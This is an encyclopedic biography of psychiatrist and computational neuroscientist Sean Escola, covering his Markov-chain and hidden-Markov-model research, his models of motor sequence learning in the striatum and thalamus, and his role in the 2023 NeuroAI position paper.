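# Sean Escola: psychiatrist, computational neuroscientist and advocate of NeuroAI

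## Training in computer science, medicine and neural theory at Columbia, 1997 to 2014

Sean Escola is an American psychiatrist and computational neuroscientist. He is chief neuroscientist and venture partner at Protocol Labs, a technology company best known for the Filecoin data-storage network, according to Deep Tech Week's *Sean Escola*. He also treats patients in a small private practice. He ran a theory laboratory at Columbia University in New York from 2014 to 2024, and in 2023 he was co-first author of a paper calling for large public investment in NeuroAI.

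Computational neuroscience uses mathematical models to study what the brain's neurons and circuits compute. NeuroAI is research that joins neuroscience and artificial intelligence. Grace Hwang helped to organise a NeuroAI workshop for the BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme. In an interview with Middlebrooks, *Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco discuss the future of NeuroAI* (2024), she said that some researchers use the word to mean using AI to understand the brain, while others mean using insights from neuroscience to build better AI. Escola is mainly interested in building better AI. On his website, he describes his Columbia laboratory as a place that studied how natural intelligence can inform artificial intelligence.

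### Degrees

Escola took all his degrees at Columbia. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he entered Columbia College in September 1997 and received a BA in biochemistry and computer science in October 2001. As an undergraduate he was a teaching assistant in six computer science courses, including one on artificial intelligence. He stayed on for a master's degree in computer science, finishing the work in December 2002 and receiving the degree in February 2003. In his first term as a master's student he taught introductory programming to a class of 80.

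In July 2003 he entered Columbia's medical school on the joint MD-PhD track. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid his tuition and a stipend. From 2005 to the end of 2008 he worked in the graduate school. In 2007 he published his first paper, with Ilya Nemenman and three others. They tried to reconstruct the network of chemical reactions in a cell from measurements of the chemicals alone, using simulated red blood cells. He received his PhD with distinction in February 2009, for a thesis titled *Markov chains, neural responses, and optimal temporal computations*, and his MD in May 2010.

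His thesis adviser was Liam Paninski, a statistician at Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. Paninski's own doctoral thesis at New York University, *Some rigorous results on the neural coding problem* (2003), was about how the activity of neurons represents information. His group at Columbia built statistical models of neural recordings, often including unmeasured influences. Kulkarni and Paninski (2007), in *Common-input models for multiple neural spike-train data*, modelled neurons that share an unobserved input. Wu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009), in *Neural Decoding of Hand Motion Using a Linear State-Space Model*, estimated hand movements from activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer most directly involved in controlling movement, and added hidden variables for factors such as attention and muscle activity. Escola's doctorate produced two papers, an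 earlier one closer to physics and a later one that belongs to this line of work.

### Reliable signals from random steps

Escola, Eisele and colleagues (2009), in *Maximally Reliable Markov Chains Under Energy Constraints*, started from the problem of how the eye responds consistently to single particles of light. One particle can activate a molecule of rhodopsin in the retina, which then switches on copies of another protein until the cell shuts the rhodopsin off. If the shut-off time varied a lot, so would the signal, and vision in dim light would suffer. Earlier simulations by Hamer and colleagues could match the steadiness of real responses only if the shut-off took several steps, and Doan and colleagues later found that mutations removing some of those steps made the responses more variable. Escola and his co-authors asked more generally which arrangement of steps makes a signal most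 repeatable when a system must take some time to produce it.

They answered it for Markov chains, which are systems that move randomly between states, with the odds of each move depending only on the present state. In the continuous-time version, the system waits in each state for a random period, and its chance of leaving in the next instant stays the same however long it has already waited. These waiting times have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so a single step is a very unreliable way to time an interval.

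Timing is more precise with several steps in series than with one. Suppose a chain has M steps in a line, with no way back, and each takes a time τ on average. The average total is Mτ. Because the waits are independent, their variances add to Mτ², so the standard deviation of the total is √M × τ. Dividing by the mean gives a relative spread of 1/√M, so halving the spread takes four times as many steps. If the whole process lasts one second on average, the standard deviation is one second with one step, 0.2 seconds with 25 steps and 0.1 seconds with 100.

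One might hope to beat this with a cleverer layout, using branches or loops. The paper's main theorem rules that out. For any chain of N states, the variance of the travel time divided by the square of its mean is at least 1/(N−1), and only the one-way line with equal rates reaches that limit. (A line of N states has N−1 steps, so this is the 1/√M rule squared.)

The proof is by induction. A two-state chain has a single step and meets the limit exactly. For a larger chain, the journey consists of the time spent in the starting state, including any loops back to it, with mean L, and the final trip through the other N−1 states, with mean P. The variance of the starting part is at least L². If the theorem holds for the smaller chain, the variance of the final trip is at least P²/(N−2). The relative variance of the whole journey is then at least (L² + P²/(N−2))/(L+P)², whose minimum is 1/(N−1).

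The theorem alone would permit any degree of precision, since one could always add states, but rhodopsin appears to use only eight or nine. Escola and colleagues explored energy as the explanation. In the theory of chemical reaction rates, a step that can never reverse needs an infinite drop in energy. Even a nearly irreversible step requires a lot of energy, because the system must restore what it lost when it resets. So they limited the chain's total energy and had a computer search for the least variable design within that limit.

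They tried two rules for how a chain uses energy. Under the first, any imbalance between the forward and backward rates of a pair of states takes energy. As the available energy falls, the best chain keeps its one-way steps at the start, and the system drifts back and forth at the far end before it finishes. With no energy at all it drifts the whole way, and extra states hardly help; the paper's formula gives a spread of about 62% for 25 steps and 55% for 100. Under the second rule, it takes energy to keep states apart by holding transition rates close to zero. States then merge as the available energy falls, and below a certain level an intact four-state line works better than a degraded line of five. Both rules lead to much the same design, a one-way line whose useful length depends on the energy available. Connecting states at random didn't help; in 2,000 random chains at each size, the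 variability approached that of a single step as the number of states grew.

The mathematical result holds for systems without memory, but its application to biology is less certain. Rhodopsin fits the theory, since in the best kinetic model of its shut-off, each state contributes the same average share of the signal, as the optimum requires. But the rhodopsin findings prompted the theory, so they are not an independent test of it, and the paper does not measure how much energy the steps use in a real cell. It also mentions a simpler possibility, that eight or nine states already reduce this source of noise below the others in the visual system. Theorists have continued to work on the trade-off. *Universal energy-accuracy tradeoffs in nonequilibrium cellular sensing* (2020) uses Markov chains to study how the accuracy of a cell's receptors depends on the energy they use.

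Miller and Wang had shown in a 2006 model that groups of neurons could act as a clock by switching one another on in series, in a one-way line. They used the model to explain Weber's law, the finding that people's and animals' errors in judging time grow in proportion to the length of the interval. Escola and colleagues pointed out that any timing mechanism that can be described as a Markov chain would obey Weber's law, so the law cannot show that the brain uses a one-way line. Their theorem shows only that the line would be the most precise of these mechanisms.

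### Inferring states that nobody can see

The 2009 paper was about designing a chain of states. In *Hidden Markov Models for the Stimulus-Response Relationships of Multistate Neural Systems*, Escola, Fontanini and colleagues (2011) studied how to detect such a chain in brain recordings. Two co-authors, Alfredo Fontanini and Don Katz, had recorded from the taste area of the rat cortex.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A common model of how a stimulus produces spikes, the generalized linear model (GLM), gives each neuron a fixed filter, which is a set of weights for how strongly each part of the stimulus drives it. The model adds up the weighted stimulus and converts the sum into a firing rate. But real neurons can change how they respond. Cells in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, fire steadily at some times and in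 bursts at others, and experiments on rabbits had found that their response to the same stimulus differs between the two modes. A cell in sensory cortex might likewise respond to a stimulus when the surrounding network is in an attentive state, but not when other brain activity overwhelms the stimulus's effect.

A hidden Markov model is a statistical model used to infer unseen states, which follow a Markov chain, from the data they produce. Here the data are spikes and the hidden state belongs to the whole network. Escola and colleagues gave each neuron a separate filter for every state, and let the stimulus and the neuron's own recent spikes affect the jumps between states. For a single neuron, a model with N states needs N² stimulus filters.

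The filters and the hidden states have to be estimated together, because each estimate depends on the other. The standard method is expectation-maximization, which starts from guessed filters. It goes forward and backward through the recording to compute the probability of each hidden state at every moment, given all the spikes. It then adjusts the filters to make the recorded spikes as likely as possible, weighting each moment by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. No round can make the fit worse, but the procedure can get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Escola and his co-authors showed that with suitable formulas for the firing and jump rates, each adjustment has a single best answer that a computer can find easily.

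They first tested the method on artificial neurons, where the right answer was known. One neuron switched between steady and burst firing. In 100 runs, each on 2,000 seconds of simulated spikes, the procedure recovered the true filters to within its error bars and assigned the true state the higher probability 92% of the time. For a second neuron, which switched between attending to a stimulus and ignoring it, the figure was 95%. An ordinary GLM fitted to the second neuron produced a misleading filter, which apparently blended the neuron's behaviour in both states with the stimulus that makes it start attending. These tests show that the algorithm works on data generated by such a model, but not whether brains work that way.

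The recorded data came from 424 trials in which awake rats tasted something sweet, salty, sour or bitter while electrodes picked up six to ten neurons at once. Katz, Fontanini and others had already noticed that the neurons tended to change their firing rates together, but at a different moment on each trial. If a neuron jumps from a low rate to a high one at varying times, the usual method of averaging the trials shows a smooth climb that happened on no actual trial, whereas a hidden Markov model can preserve the jumps.

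Escola and colleagues compared the methods by fitting each to all but one of the comparable trials and scoring its prediction of the trial left out. The hidden Markov models generally did better than the averages. Accounting for each neuron's own recent spikes improved the predictions much more. A neuron can hardly fire again immediately after a spike, so a model that ignores recent spikes predicts badly at those moments. They warned against reading too much into the size of this gain, because their score is especially sensitive to errors where the true chance of a spike is close to zero. The rat data also had no changing stimulus to fit, so they tested the stimulus filters, the most ambitious part of the framework, only in simulation.

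A result in a footnote connects the two papers. The time the taste network spent in each state was somewhat more regular than a single random step would produce. Given the 2009 theorem, a natural guess is that each state contains several smaller steps, though the 2011 paper did not test this.

The State University of New York's record for *Hidden Markov models for the stimulus-response relationships of multistate neural systems* lists 52 citations in Scopus. Researchers still use this type of model, usually calling it a GLM-HMM. *Uncovering internal states with a robust shared-state multi-neuron GLM-HMM framework* (2026) develops it further for animals whose brain activity changes as they become hungry, tired or disengaged.

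### Residency and networks that generate sequences

Escola trained as a psychiatrist from July 2010 to June 2014 at New York Presbyterian Hospital, the New York State Psychiatric Institute and Columbia. A Leon Levy Fellowship, a private grant, covered salary and research costs throughout his clinical training and let him keep working on theory. NYU Langone Health's *Leon Levy Fellowship in Neuroscience* says the hospital's version of the award supports early-career researchers whose risky work may not attract ordinary grants.

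His collaborator in these years was Larry Abbott, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia whom the 2009 paper thanks for discussions. A hidden Markov model can be used to detect that a network has moved from one state to another, but it doesn't explain how the neurons cause the change. Escola and Abbott studied this question using recurrent neural networks, simulated networks whose neurons feed back onto one another, so that activity can continue and change without new input. The 2011 paper had already noted that such networks can have several stable patterns of activity, which could correspond to the states of a hidden Markov model, and cited work on building a network that behaves like a chosen Markov chain.

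Escola lists no publications between 2011 and 2017, so the record of the collaboration consists of talks and posters. In early 2013 he and Abbott presented a poster on networks that switch states by themselves, and in April they presented a talk on a model for flexible sequence generation. By June 2014, the last month of his residency, the work had turned to specific brain regions. A talk in Jerusalem presented sequence-generating networks as a new view of the cortex, the thalamus and the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select and learn actions. That November he opened a laboratory at Columbia, and its main subject became how those three regions together produce and learn sequences of movement.

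## The Columbia laboratory and psychiatric practice, 2014 to 2024

According to his CV, Escola was an assistant professor in the Division of Systems Neuroscience of Columbia's psychiatry department, and an affiliate of the university's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, from November 2014 to June 2024. In July 2026 a clinical profile, Columbia University's *G Sean Escola, MD*, still listed him as an assistant professor who was accepting new patients. The profile is probably out of date, since he wrote the CV three months after the job ended and his website also lists the post as a past one.

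He gave Columbia's Zuckerman Institute as an address on some papers, including *Thalamic control of cortical dynamics in a model of flexible motor sequencing* (2021), written with Laureline Logiaco and Larry Abbott, but his CV lists no post there. Columbia researchers treat the institute and the centre as separate affiliations. For example, *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (2025), by Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues, lists both.

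An NIH Director's Early Independence Award gave the new laboratory $250,000 a year for five years from September 2014. The project was about the internal states of neural circuits, and its title mentioned data analysis, modelling and disease. Two more federal grants of the same size followed in 2017, both for research on movement.

### What changes with practice

The laboratory mainly studied how the brain moves from slow, flexible control to automatic control. A pianist reading a new piece, for example, has to choose each note, but after months of practice can play it quickly and with little thought.

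Its models involve a circuit with three main parts. The motor cortex sends commands through the spinal cord towards the muscles, and also sends signals to the striatum, the main input of the basal ganglia. The striatum also receives signals from the thalamus. The basal ganglia influence movement by two routes, one to the brainstem, which can produce basic movements by itself, and one through the thalamus back to the motor cortex.

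Bence Ölveczky, a Harvard neuroscientist who later co-wrote the NeuroAI paper, and his group found that rats without a motor cortex could not learn a precisely timed sequence of lever presses. But rats that lost their motor cortex after learning the sequence could still perform it, so some structure below the cortex must be able to run a practised skill.

### The cortex as tutor

Other researchers had found that striatal neurons fire in a fixed order during practised behaviour, and that this pattern can stretch up to fivefold when an animal has to wait longer for a reward. In *Learning multiple variable-speed sequences in striatum via cortical tutoring* (2017), James Murray and Escola proposed a model to explain both findings, in which the motor cortex teaches the sequence to the striatum. Murray was then at the Center for Theoretical Neuroscience and later moved to the University of Oregon.

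Most neurons in the striatum inhibit their neighbours. In the model they form clusters, and the active cluster keeps the others silent. Its inhibitory connections weaken with use, however, while all the clusters receive steady excitation from outside. Eventually the excitation outweighs the inhibition in the cluster that is inhibited least, and that cluster fires next. The pattern of weaker connections therefore determines the order of the sequence.

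The level of outside excitation sets the speed of the sequence, so the sequence can slow down without any change in what the network has learned. Suppose the inhibition starts at a strength of 1 and decays towards a floor β with a time constant τ. The next cluster takes over when the inhibition falls to x, the level of excitation relative to the weakened connection. In the idealized case this takes T = τ ln[(1 − β)/(x − β)]. With a floor of 0.2, excitation of 0.6 gives a wait of about 0.7τ, and excitation of 0.25 gives about 2.8τ, four times as long.

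The learning rule is anti-Hebbian. Under Hebbian learning, connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. Here the inhibitory connection from one cluster to another grows weaker if the two fire together or in close succession, and stronger if the first fires without the second. During training, the cortex sends each cluster its own timed input, making the clusters fire in a particular order. After 20 cycles in the simulations, the connections had stored that order, and steady input alone could set off the sequence. The cortex no longer had to supply the timing, which would explain why trained rats can manage without it.

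The model predicts that exciting the striatum more strongly should speed up an animal's movements or its sense of time. It also depends on a learning rule that experiments had only half confirmed. They had shown that these inhibitory connections strengthen when only the sending neuron fires, but Murray and Escola knew of no test of whether the connections weaken when both neurons fire. If they don't, learned connections inside the striatum are unlikely to shape the sequence much. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, a 2025 review, supports the idea that steady input controls speed, but proposes that the input comes from the thalamus and sets the pace of activity in the cortex.

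### Fast and slow learning

The next model, in *Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning* (Murray and Escola, 2020), moved the memory from connections inside the striatum to the connections coming into it. It drew on an earlier preprint of the findings in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022), a study that silenced each of these two inputs in rats. Without the input from the motor cortex, rats could not learn a lever-pressing skill, but silencing it after they had learned made no difference. Silencing the thalamic input disrupted the learned skill, and the rats went back to pressing the lever in ways typical of their species. Murray and Escola explained these findings by giving the two inputs different learning rules.

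They began with a single striatal neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and is either on or off. Its connections from the cortex learn quickly by correcting errors. If the neuron's answer is wrong or only barely right, the connections change enough to fix it; otherwise they don't change. Practicing a learned lesson therefore adds nothing, and later lessons gradually overwrite earlier ones. The chance of an error on an old lesson depends on the number of lessons learned since, divided by the number of inputs. A neuron with 1,000 inputs forgets as much after 500 new lessons as one with 2,000 inputs does after 1,000.

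The connections from the thalamus learn slowly by a Hebbian rule. They strengthen a little each time an input and an output occur together, whether or not the animal gets a reward. By then the cortical connections already produce the right output, so repetition strengthens the right association. The thalamus gradually takes over driving the striatum, without any visible change in behaviour.

To demonstrate this, Murray and Escola trained networks on a series of patterns and repeated one of them ten times. When they removed the cortical input, errors rose on every pattern except the repeated one. When they removed the thalamic input instead, the networks could no longer recall the repeated pattern accurately. The transfer also occurred when the cortical connections learned from rewards by trial and error, a more realistic assumption. It did not occur when both inputs learned from rewards,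 one fast and one slowly, so the explanation requires a thalamic learning rule that does not depend on reward.

That rule also produces habits. After long practice on one response, the network was slow to switch to another when the reward changed, and with enough practice it never switched. Murray and Escola suggested that the model might also describe addiction and compulsion, in which people repeat behaviour despite bad outcomes.

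They predicted that disrupting the motor cortex would matter less the longer an animal had practised, and that the animal would become resistant only some time after mastering the task. A mouse study had already found this. They also predicted that striatal activity driven by the cortex alone would come to resemble activity driven by the thalamus alone. The most direct test would be to block learning at the thalamic connections, in which case the animal should still learn the skill but continue to need its cortex. This is difficult because the cortical and thalamic connections use the same chemical messenger, glutamate, so it is hard to block one without affecting the other.

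The model fits human memory for facts poorly. Its memories fade exponentially, whereas people's fade more slowly over long periods, roughly as a power law. It also learns best when repetitions are close together, while people benefit from spacing them out. These failures matter less for motor skills, since the brain appears to store facts through a different system.

### Joining movements in new orders

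A dancer can combine familiar steps into a new dance and learn new steps without forgetting the old ones. The 2021 model, by Logiaco and colleagues, is mainly about how the brain does this, though in the 2017 model outside input could already select stored sequences and join them into longer ones. In the 2021 model, the basal ganglia choose the next movement, and the cortex and thalamus prepare and perform it. The basal ganglia normally keep the thalamic units silent. To start a movement, they release one unit, which can then exchange signals with the cortex.

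During a movement, cortical activity c follows the equation dc/dt = −c + (J + uvᵀ)c. J stands for the fixed connections within the cortex, v for the connections from the cortex to the released thalamic unit, and u for the connections back. The activity is a sum of simple waves, each fading and oscillating at its own rate, and the motor output is a weighted sum of these waves. If the cortex lacks waves of the right speed for a movement, it can produce that movement only through very large activities that almost cancel out. Logiaco and colleagues derived a formula for v that guarantees a chosen set of waves. In their example, a single thalamic unit with 1,000 adjustable connections produced 20 chosen waves in a cortex of 500 neurons, which has 250,000 possible internal connections.

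Even with the right waves, a 1% error in the cortex's starting state could ruin the output if the values of u were chosen at random, so they optimized u to resist such noise. They also added a larger group of thalamic units, a tenth as many as the cortical neurons, that operates only between movements. This group quickly brings the cortex to the starting state for the next movement, whatever the last one was, so the animal does not have to practise each transition.

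Each movement in the model has its own thalamic unit, so learning a new movement can't overwrite an old one. But the connections were calculated mathematically, and the model has no biological learning rule to show how a brain would find them. The model implies that different movements should involve different thalamic cells, with another group active during all transitions. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, a separate 2021 paper, also describes a thalamic loop that switches on to prepare a movement and off when the movement begins. It predicts that exciting the basal ganglia's output neurons during preparation should slow preparation down.

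The review *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* describes the 2021 model as a plausible neural version of a switching linear dynamical system, a statistical model that switches between modes with different dynamics. Such models are closely related to the hidden Markov models in Escola's doctoral work.

In *Thalamocortical motor circuit insights for more robust hierarchical control of complex sequences* (2020), Logiaco and Escola had meanwhile applied an earlier version of the thalamic model to a problem in AI. They wanted networks to produce ten short signals in any order, which allows 90 transitions between different signals. Networks trained on all 90 did well, but the number of transitions to train grows roughly with the square of the number of signals. Networks trained on each signal separately learned all ten, but they made larger errors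 on every signal when it followed another, and they failed badly on some transitions.

The thalamic model, with 99 cortical units and 50 units for transitions, had no such failures. Adding a similar 50-unit transition module to the ordinary networks also eliminated their failures, although these networks lacked the thalamic model's mathematical guarantee of reaching the right starting state. Logiaco and Escola hoped that this research would eventually help robots keep learning from experience, and they raised universal basic income as a possible response to the job losses that such robots might cause.

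The tests used simple artificial signals, so they are a long way from controlling a robot. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026) builds on the idea by treating each thalamic loop as an adapter, a small trainable addition to a shared network. It presents an algorithm for learning movements and selecting among them, two problems that the 2021 model left open.

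### Rats at a three-key piano

Escola also worked with Ölveczky, Kevin Mizes of Harvard and Jack Lindsey of Columbia on experiments that compared flexible and automatic movement. For *Dissociating the contributions of sensorimotor striatum*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2023) trained rats to press three levers in one of 12 possible sequences for water. In some trials, lights showed the rat which lever to press next. In others, the rat had to repeat from memory a sequence it had seen in earlier trials. In separate sessions, each rat performed the same sequence every day for months until it became automatic. That sequence was also one of the 12, so the researchers could compare the same movements under all three conditions.

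Twelve trained rats succeeded on average in 60% of the trials with lights, 44% of those from memory and 80% of the automatic ones. Choosing at random among the 12 possible sequences would succeed about 8% of the time. About 64% of the errors in automatic trials were physical misses, such as swiping at the correct lever but failing to press it. Physical misses made up 18% of the errors in trials with lights, where most errors came from going to the wrong lever.

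The researchers recorded 579 neurons in four rats, in the part of the striatum most closely tied to movement. The activity was very similar in all three conditions. It tracked the direction and speed of the rat's movements and carried little information about the order of the presses. Judging by the recordings alone, the striatum seemed to play the same role in each condition.

By contrast, when the team destroyed this region in seven rats, success fell almost to chance both on the automatic sequence and when the rats worked from memory. With lights to guide them, the rats soon did about as well as before. Their movements became slower and more variable in every condition. Lesions to a neighbouring part of the striatum in six other rats had no lasting effect.

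Mizes and colleagues concluded that the striatum supplies the fine detail of learned movements. In an automatic sequence, each movement leads directly into the next, so losing the detail also destroys the order. Lights can restore the order by showing the rat where to go. They noted a parallel with Parkinson's disease, in which patients who cannot produce a sequence unaided can sometimes do so with visual or sound cues. Their simulated network reproduced the main results for the automatic and light-guided trials. They did not simulate the memory trials, which are the harder case because the sequences changed often and still depended on the striatum.

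These findings support the claim in both of Murray and Escola's models that practised sequences depend on the striatum. They are harder to reconcile with the idea in the 2020 model that the striatum drives behaviour from the start and only its inputs change with practice. Light-guided sequences survived without the relevant part of the striatum, so some other circuit must be able to produce them.

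A more serious problem for the 2017 model is that its clusters mark positions in a sequence, but the researchers could not generally determine a rat's position in the sequence from its striatal activity. They also left out connections among the neurons in their simulated striatum, on the grounds that real connections there are weak and sparse. Murray and Escola had stored the whole sequence in such connections, arguing that many neurons firing together could make up for their weakness.

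The findings of Mizes and colleagues challenge the 2021 model less directly. In that model, the basal ganglia choose movements, and Mizes and colleagues found that a simulated striatum that signalled only the boundaries between movements did not behave like the real one. But the model mainly concerns sequences that animals generate without cues, and the output of the basal ganglia, while the recordings came from their input.

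The 2023 study did not establish which circuit guides the cued sequences. The same four researchers then studied the motor cortex in a 2024 *Nature Neuroscience* paper. Escola's CV lists the preprint as *Motor cortex is required for flexible but not automatic motor sequences*. That finding agrees with the 2020 prediction that practice makes the cortex less necessary.

Predictability may matter as well as practice. Dragoi, Loschinskey and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic engagement of the motor cortex in controlling movement*, found that the motor cortex of mice stays engaged while the animal faces uncertainty and disengages rapidly once actions and outcomes become predictable. The slow transfer in the 2020 model cannot produce such quick changes. The 2017 model fits this finding better because its striatum can switch rapidly between following the cortex and running by itself.

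### Clinical work and research on psychosis

Escola saw patients for much of this period. According to his CV, he was an attending psychiatrist in the emergency room at New York Presbyterian Hospital from July 2014 to April 2017, and again in 2021 and 2022. For most of the time in between, he was chief executive of Herophilus, his drug-discovery company. From January 2021 until he left Columbia, he also worked in its faculty practice, ColumbiaDoctors. In his private practice, he treats adults with medication and psychotherapy. An earlier version of his website listed psychodynamic psychotherapy, which explores how unconscious feelings and past experience affect a person's present life.

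Escola combined psychiatry and theory most directly in a project on auditory hallucinations, such as hearing voices. In April 2024 the NIH began funding him to test a circuit-level computational model of these hallucinations in humans and mice, at $100,000 a year for five years. He was the principal investigator, and he still listed the grant as active that September, three months after his Columbia job had ended. His publication list at the time included no paper on hallucinations or psychosis.

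The rest of the laboratory's work was largely separate from his clinical practice. The two grants for movement research were worth $2.5 million in direct support, five times the planned total for the hallucinations project. The resulting models drew on animal experiments rather than on his patients.

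## The case for NeuroAI, 2020 to 2023

Escola's 2023 paper on NeuroAI had 27 authors. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks.

### From a conference to a paper

The paper grew out of discussions after a 2020 conference called From Neuroscience to Artificially Intelligent Systems (NAISys). Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology research institute on Long Island, had planned to hold it in March, according to IMR Press' *From Neuroscience to Artificially Intelligent Systems (NAISys)* (2021). The organisers postponed it to November and moved it online because of the pandemic. Stony Brook University's *NAISys* (2020) lists them as Raia Hadsell of the AI company DeepMind, Blake Richards of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor. Twenty of the paper's 27 authors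 were organisers or provisional speakers. Escola and Ölveczky were not, but they may have taken part, since the organisers also chose speakers from submitted abstracts.

Zador conceived the paper and wrote the first draft. He is a neuroscientist who also trained in medicine, and he co-founded COSYNE, a yearly conference on computational neuroscience, with Alexandre Pouget, a co-author of the paper. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 198 Tony Zador* (2024), he recalled that computational neuroscience and artificial neural networks were practically one field when he started graduate school in the late 1980s. He later felt he had to choose between them, and took up experiments on the connections between neurons. He began using the word "NeuroAI" around 2019, after a colleague helping him with funding proposals complained that "the intersection of neuroscience and AI" was clumsy.

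Escola was fourth author of the October 2022 preprint, *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, by Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022). By the February 2023 version he was equal first author with Zador, as he is in the journal version, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, by Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023). The paper credits Escola, Richards and Ölveczky with extensive editing. Escola moved up the author list while the journal was reviewing the manuscript, which suggests that he did much of the revision, but the credits don't show which passages he wrote.

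Escola does not seem to have published an account of how he came to NeuroAI. The nearest thing is his Bluesky tagline, "Came for the neuro; stayed for the AI." His research on movement probably led him there, but that is an inference. The preprint recommends two design principles close to his laboratory's work. One is partial autonomy, in which the lower levels of a system can keep working without instructions from above. The other is amortized control, in which a fast, automatic process gradually takes over a movement from a slow planning process, much as the thalamus takes over from the cortex in his 2020 model with Murray. However, the preprint cites none of Escola's papers. For research on this kind of control, it cites a 2019 paper co-written by Matthew Botvinick, who also co-wrote the preprint.

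### From brains to beavers

The first part of the argument is historical. When John von Neumann designed the basic layout of the modern computer in the 1940s, he drew on what little was known about the brain. Zador added in *NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay in The Transmitter, that von Neumann's 1945 report cited only one work, a paper on networks of idealized neurons. Research by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel on the cat's visual system later inspired convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image and made computer vision far more accurate. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, drew on studies of how animals learn.

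Zador and colleagues also credited recordings of neural activity with inspiring reinforcement learning, citing a 1997 paper on dopamine neurons, which signal the difference between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets. This claim is more doubtful, because here neuroscience supported an idea that AI researchers already had. Zador, Fellous and colleagues later acknowledged in a research roadmap, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had arrived at the same signal independently.

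Zador and colleagues then drew on the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that abstract thought "is a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and that it works only because it rests on much older skills of sensing and moving. They concluded that matching animals' perception and movement would be most of the work in building general AI, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. If so, AI researchers could learn a great deal from rats, mice and monkeys, which neuroscientists already study closely.

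This is the weakest step in the argument. The time evolution took to produce an ability does not show how hard it will be to engineer, and machines need not acquire abilities in the same order as animals. Language models learned to write essays and software without first learning to move around. Their success counts against the idea that abstract thought must rest on bodily skill, although it fits Moravec's better-known observation that computers often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking.

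The paper proposes an embodied Turing test to measure progress. In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Each species has its own test, but Zador and colleagues expected progress on one to help with others, since almost all animals share certain basic skills.

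They described three abilities that AI lacked. Animals engage with their surroundings, whereas robots were still poor at controlling their bodies and handling objects, even in simulation. Animals are also flexible. An AI system could learn to beat people at the video game Breakout and then fail badly when someone changed a few pixels. A self-driving car might not recognise the danger of a crate falling off a truck unless it had trained on such accidents, and it might treat a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle it must avoid. Zador and colleagues argued that animals cope better with new situations because evolution and development give them most of the skills they need, or the means to learn them quickly.

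The third ability is efficiency. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, enough to run a human brain, at about 20 watts, for about 5,700 years. Brains use so little partly because neurons use much more energy when they spike, and most are silent most of the time. Brains also process sequences in recurrent circuits, whose connections form loops. Language models use very large networks without these loops, partly because engineers lack an efficient way to train recurrent ones.

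The comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because a company can train a model once and then serve millions of people with it, and because the 20 watts exclude the evolution that produced the brain's design. But training now takes more energy. Zador and colleagues put it at about 50 gigawatt-hours for a leading model in 2026, roughly 50 times the figure for GPT-3.

The paper recommends following evolution by building artificial versions of a series of species, such as worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. At each stage, standard tests would measure whether the artificial animal could learn continually, apply old skills to new tasks and remember what it had learned. Most of this work could use virtual animals, with robots coming later.

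Zador and colleagues asked for three things: training for researchers who would be equally comfortable in neuroscience and engineering, more basic research on how the brain works as a whole, and a shared computing platform for developing virtual animals, which they compared to a particle accelerator or a large telescope. Because existing US grants mostly supported separate groups working on separate questions, Zador and colleagues suggested that the government direct the effort through its current agencies or create a new one, but they did not specify an amount of funding.

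### What changed in revision

The main addition was a fuller plan for turning the embodied Turing test into benchmarks, using data on animal behaviour, models of animals' bodies and recordings from their brains. The test needs measurements of what real animals do because few people could tell an accurate imitation of a beaver from a slightly wrong one, though most can judge whether a conversation sounds human.

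The preprint also looked forward to artificial agents that would match and perhaps surpass human abilities, while the journal version mentions only matching them. But the journal version makes a stronger claim about extending a first success. It suggests that after reproducing the behaviour of one species, researchers might find it straightforward to adapt the system to others, even humans. There was no direct evidence for this, since nobody had reproduced the behaviour of even one species.

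Zador and colleagues also revised the paper to reflect progress in language models. The preprint stated that no AI system had passed the original Turing test. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two versions. The journal version stated that language models had made substantial progress towards passing the original test, but that no system was close to passing the embodied Turing test.

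### Language models and robots since 2022

The preprint attributed many of language models' errors to a basic lack of "causal reasoning and common-sense". The models had learned words only from their patterns of use in text, with no experience of what the words describe. The journal version kept a milder form of this claim.

It soon looked out of date. Zador told Brain Inspired that, until the week he first tried ChatGPT, he had insisted to researchers at Google and DeepMind that a language model without such experience would never be any good. "I was wrong," he said. One of his test questions was what would go wrong if you made shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. An early version of ChatGPT failed it. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the journal accepted the paper, and that model could explain the problem at length. By 2024 he could no longer find questions of this kind that the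 models couldn't answer. He still thought language was only a small part of what people do.

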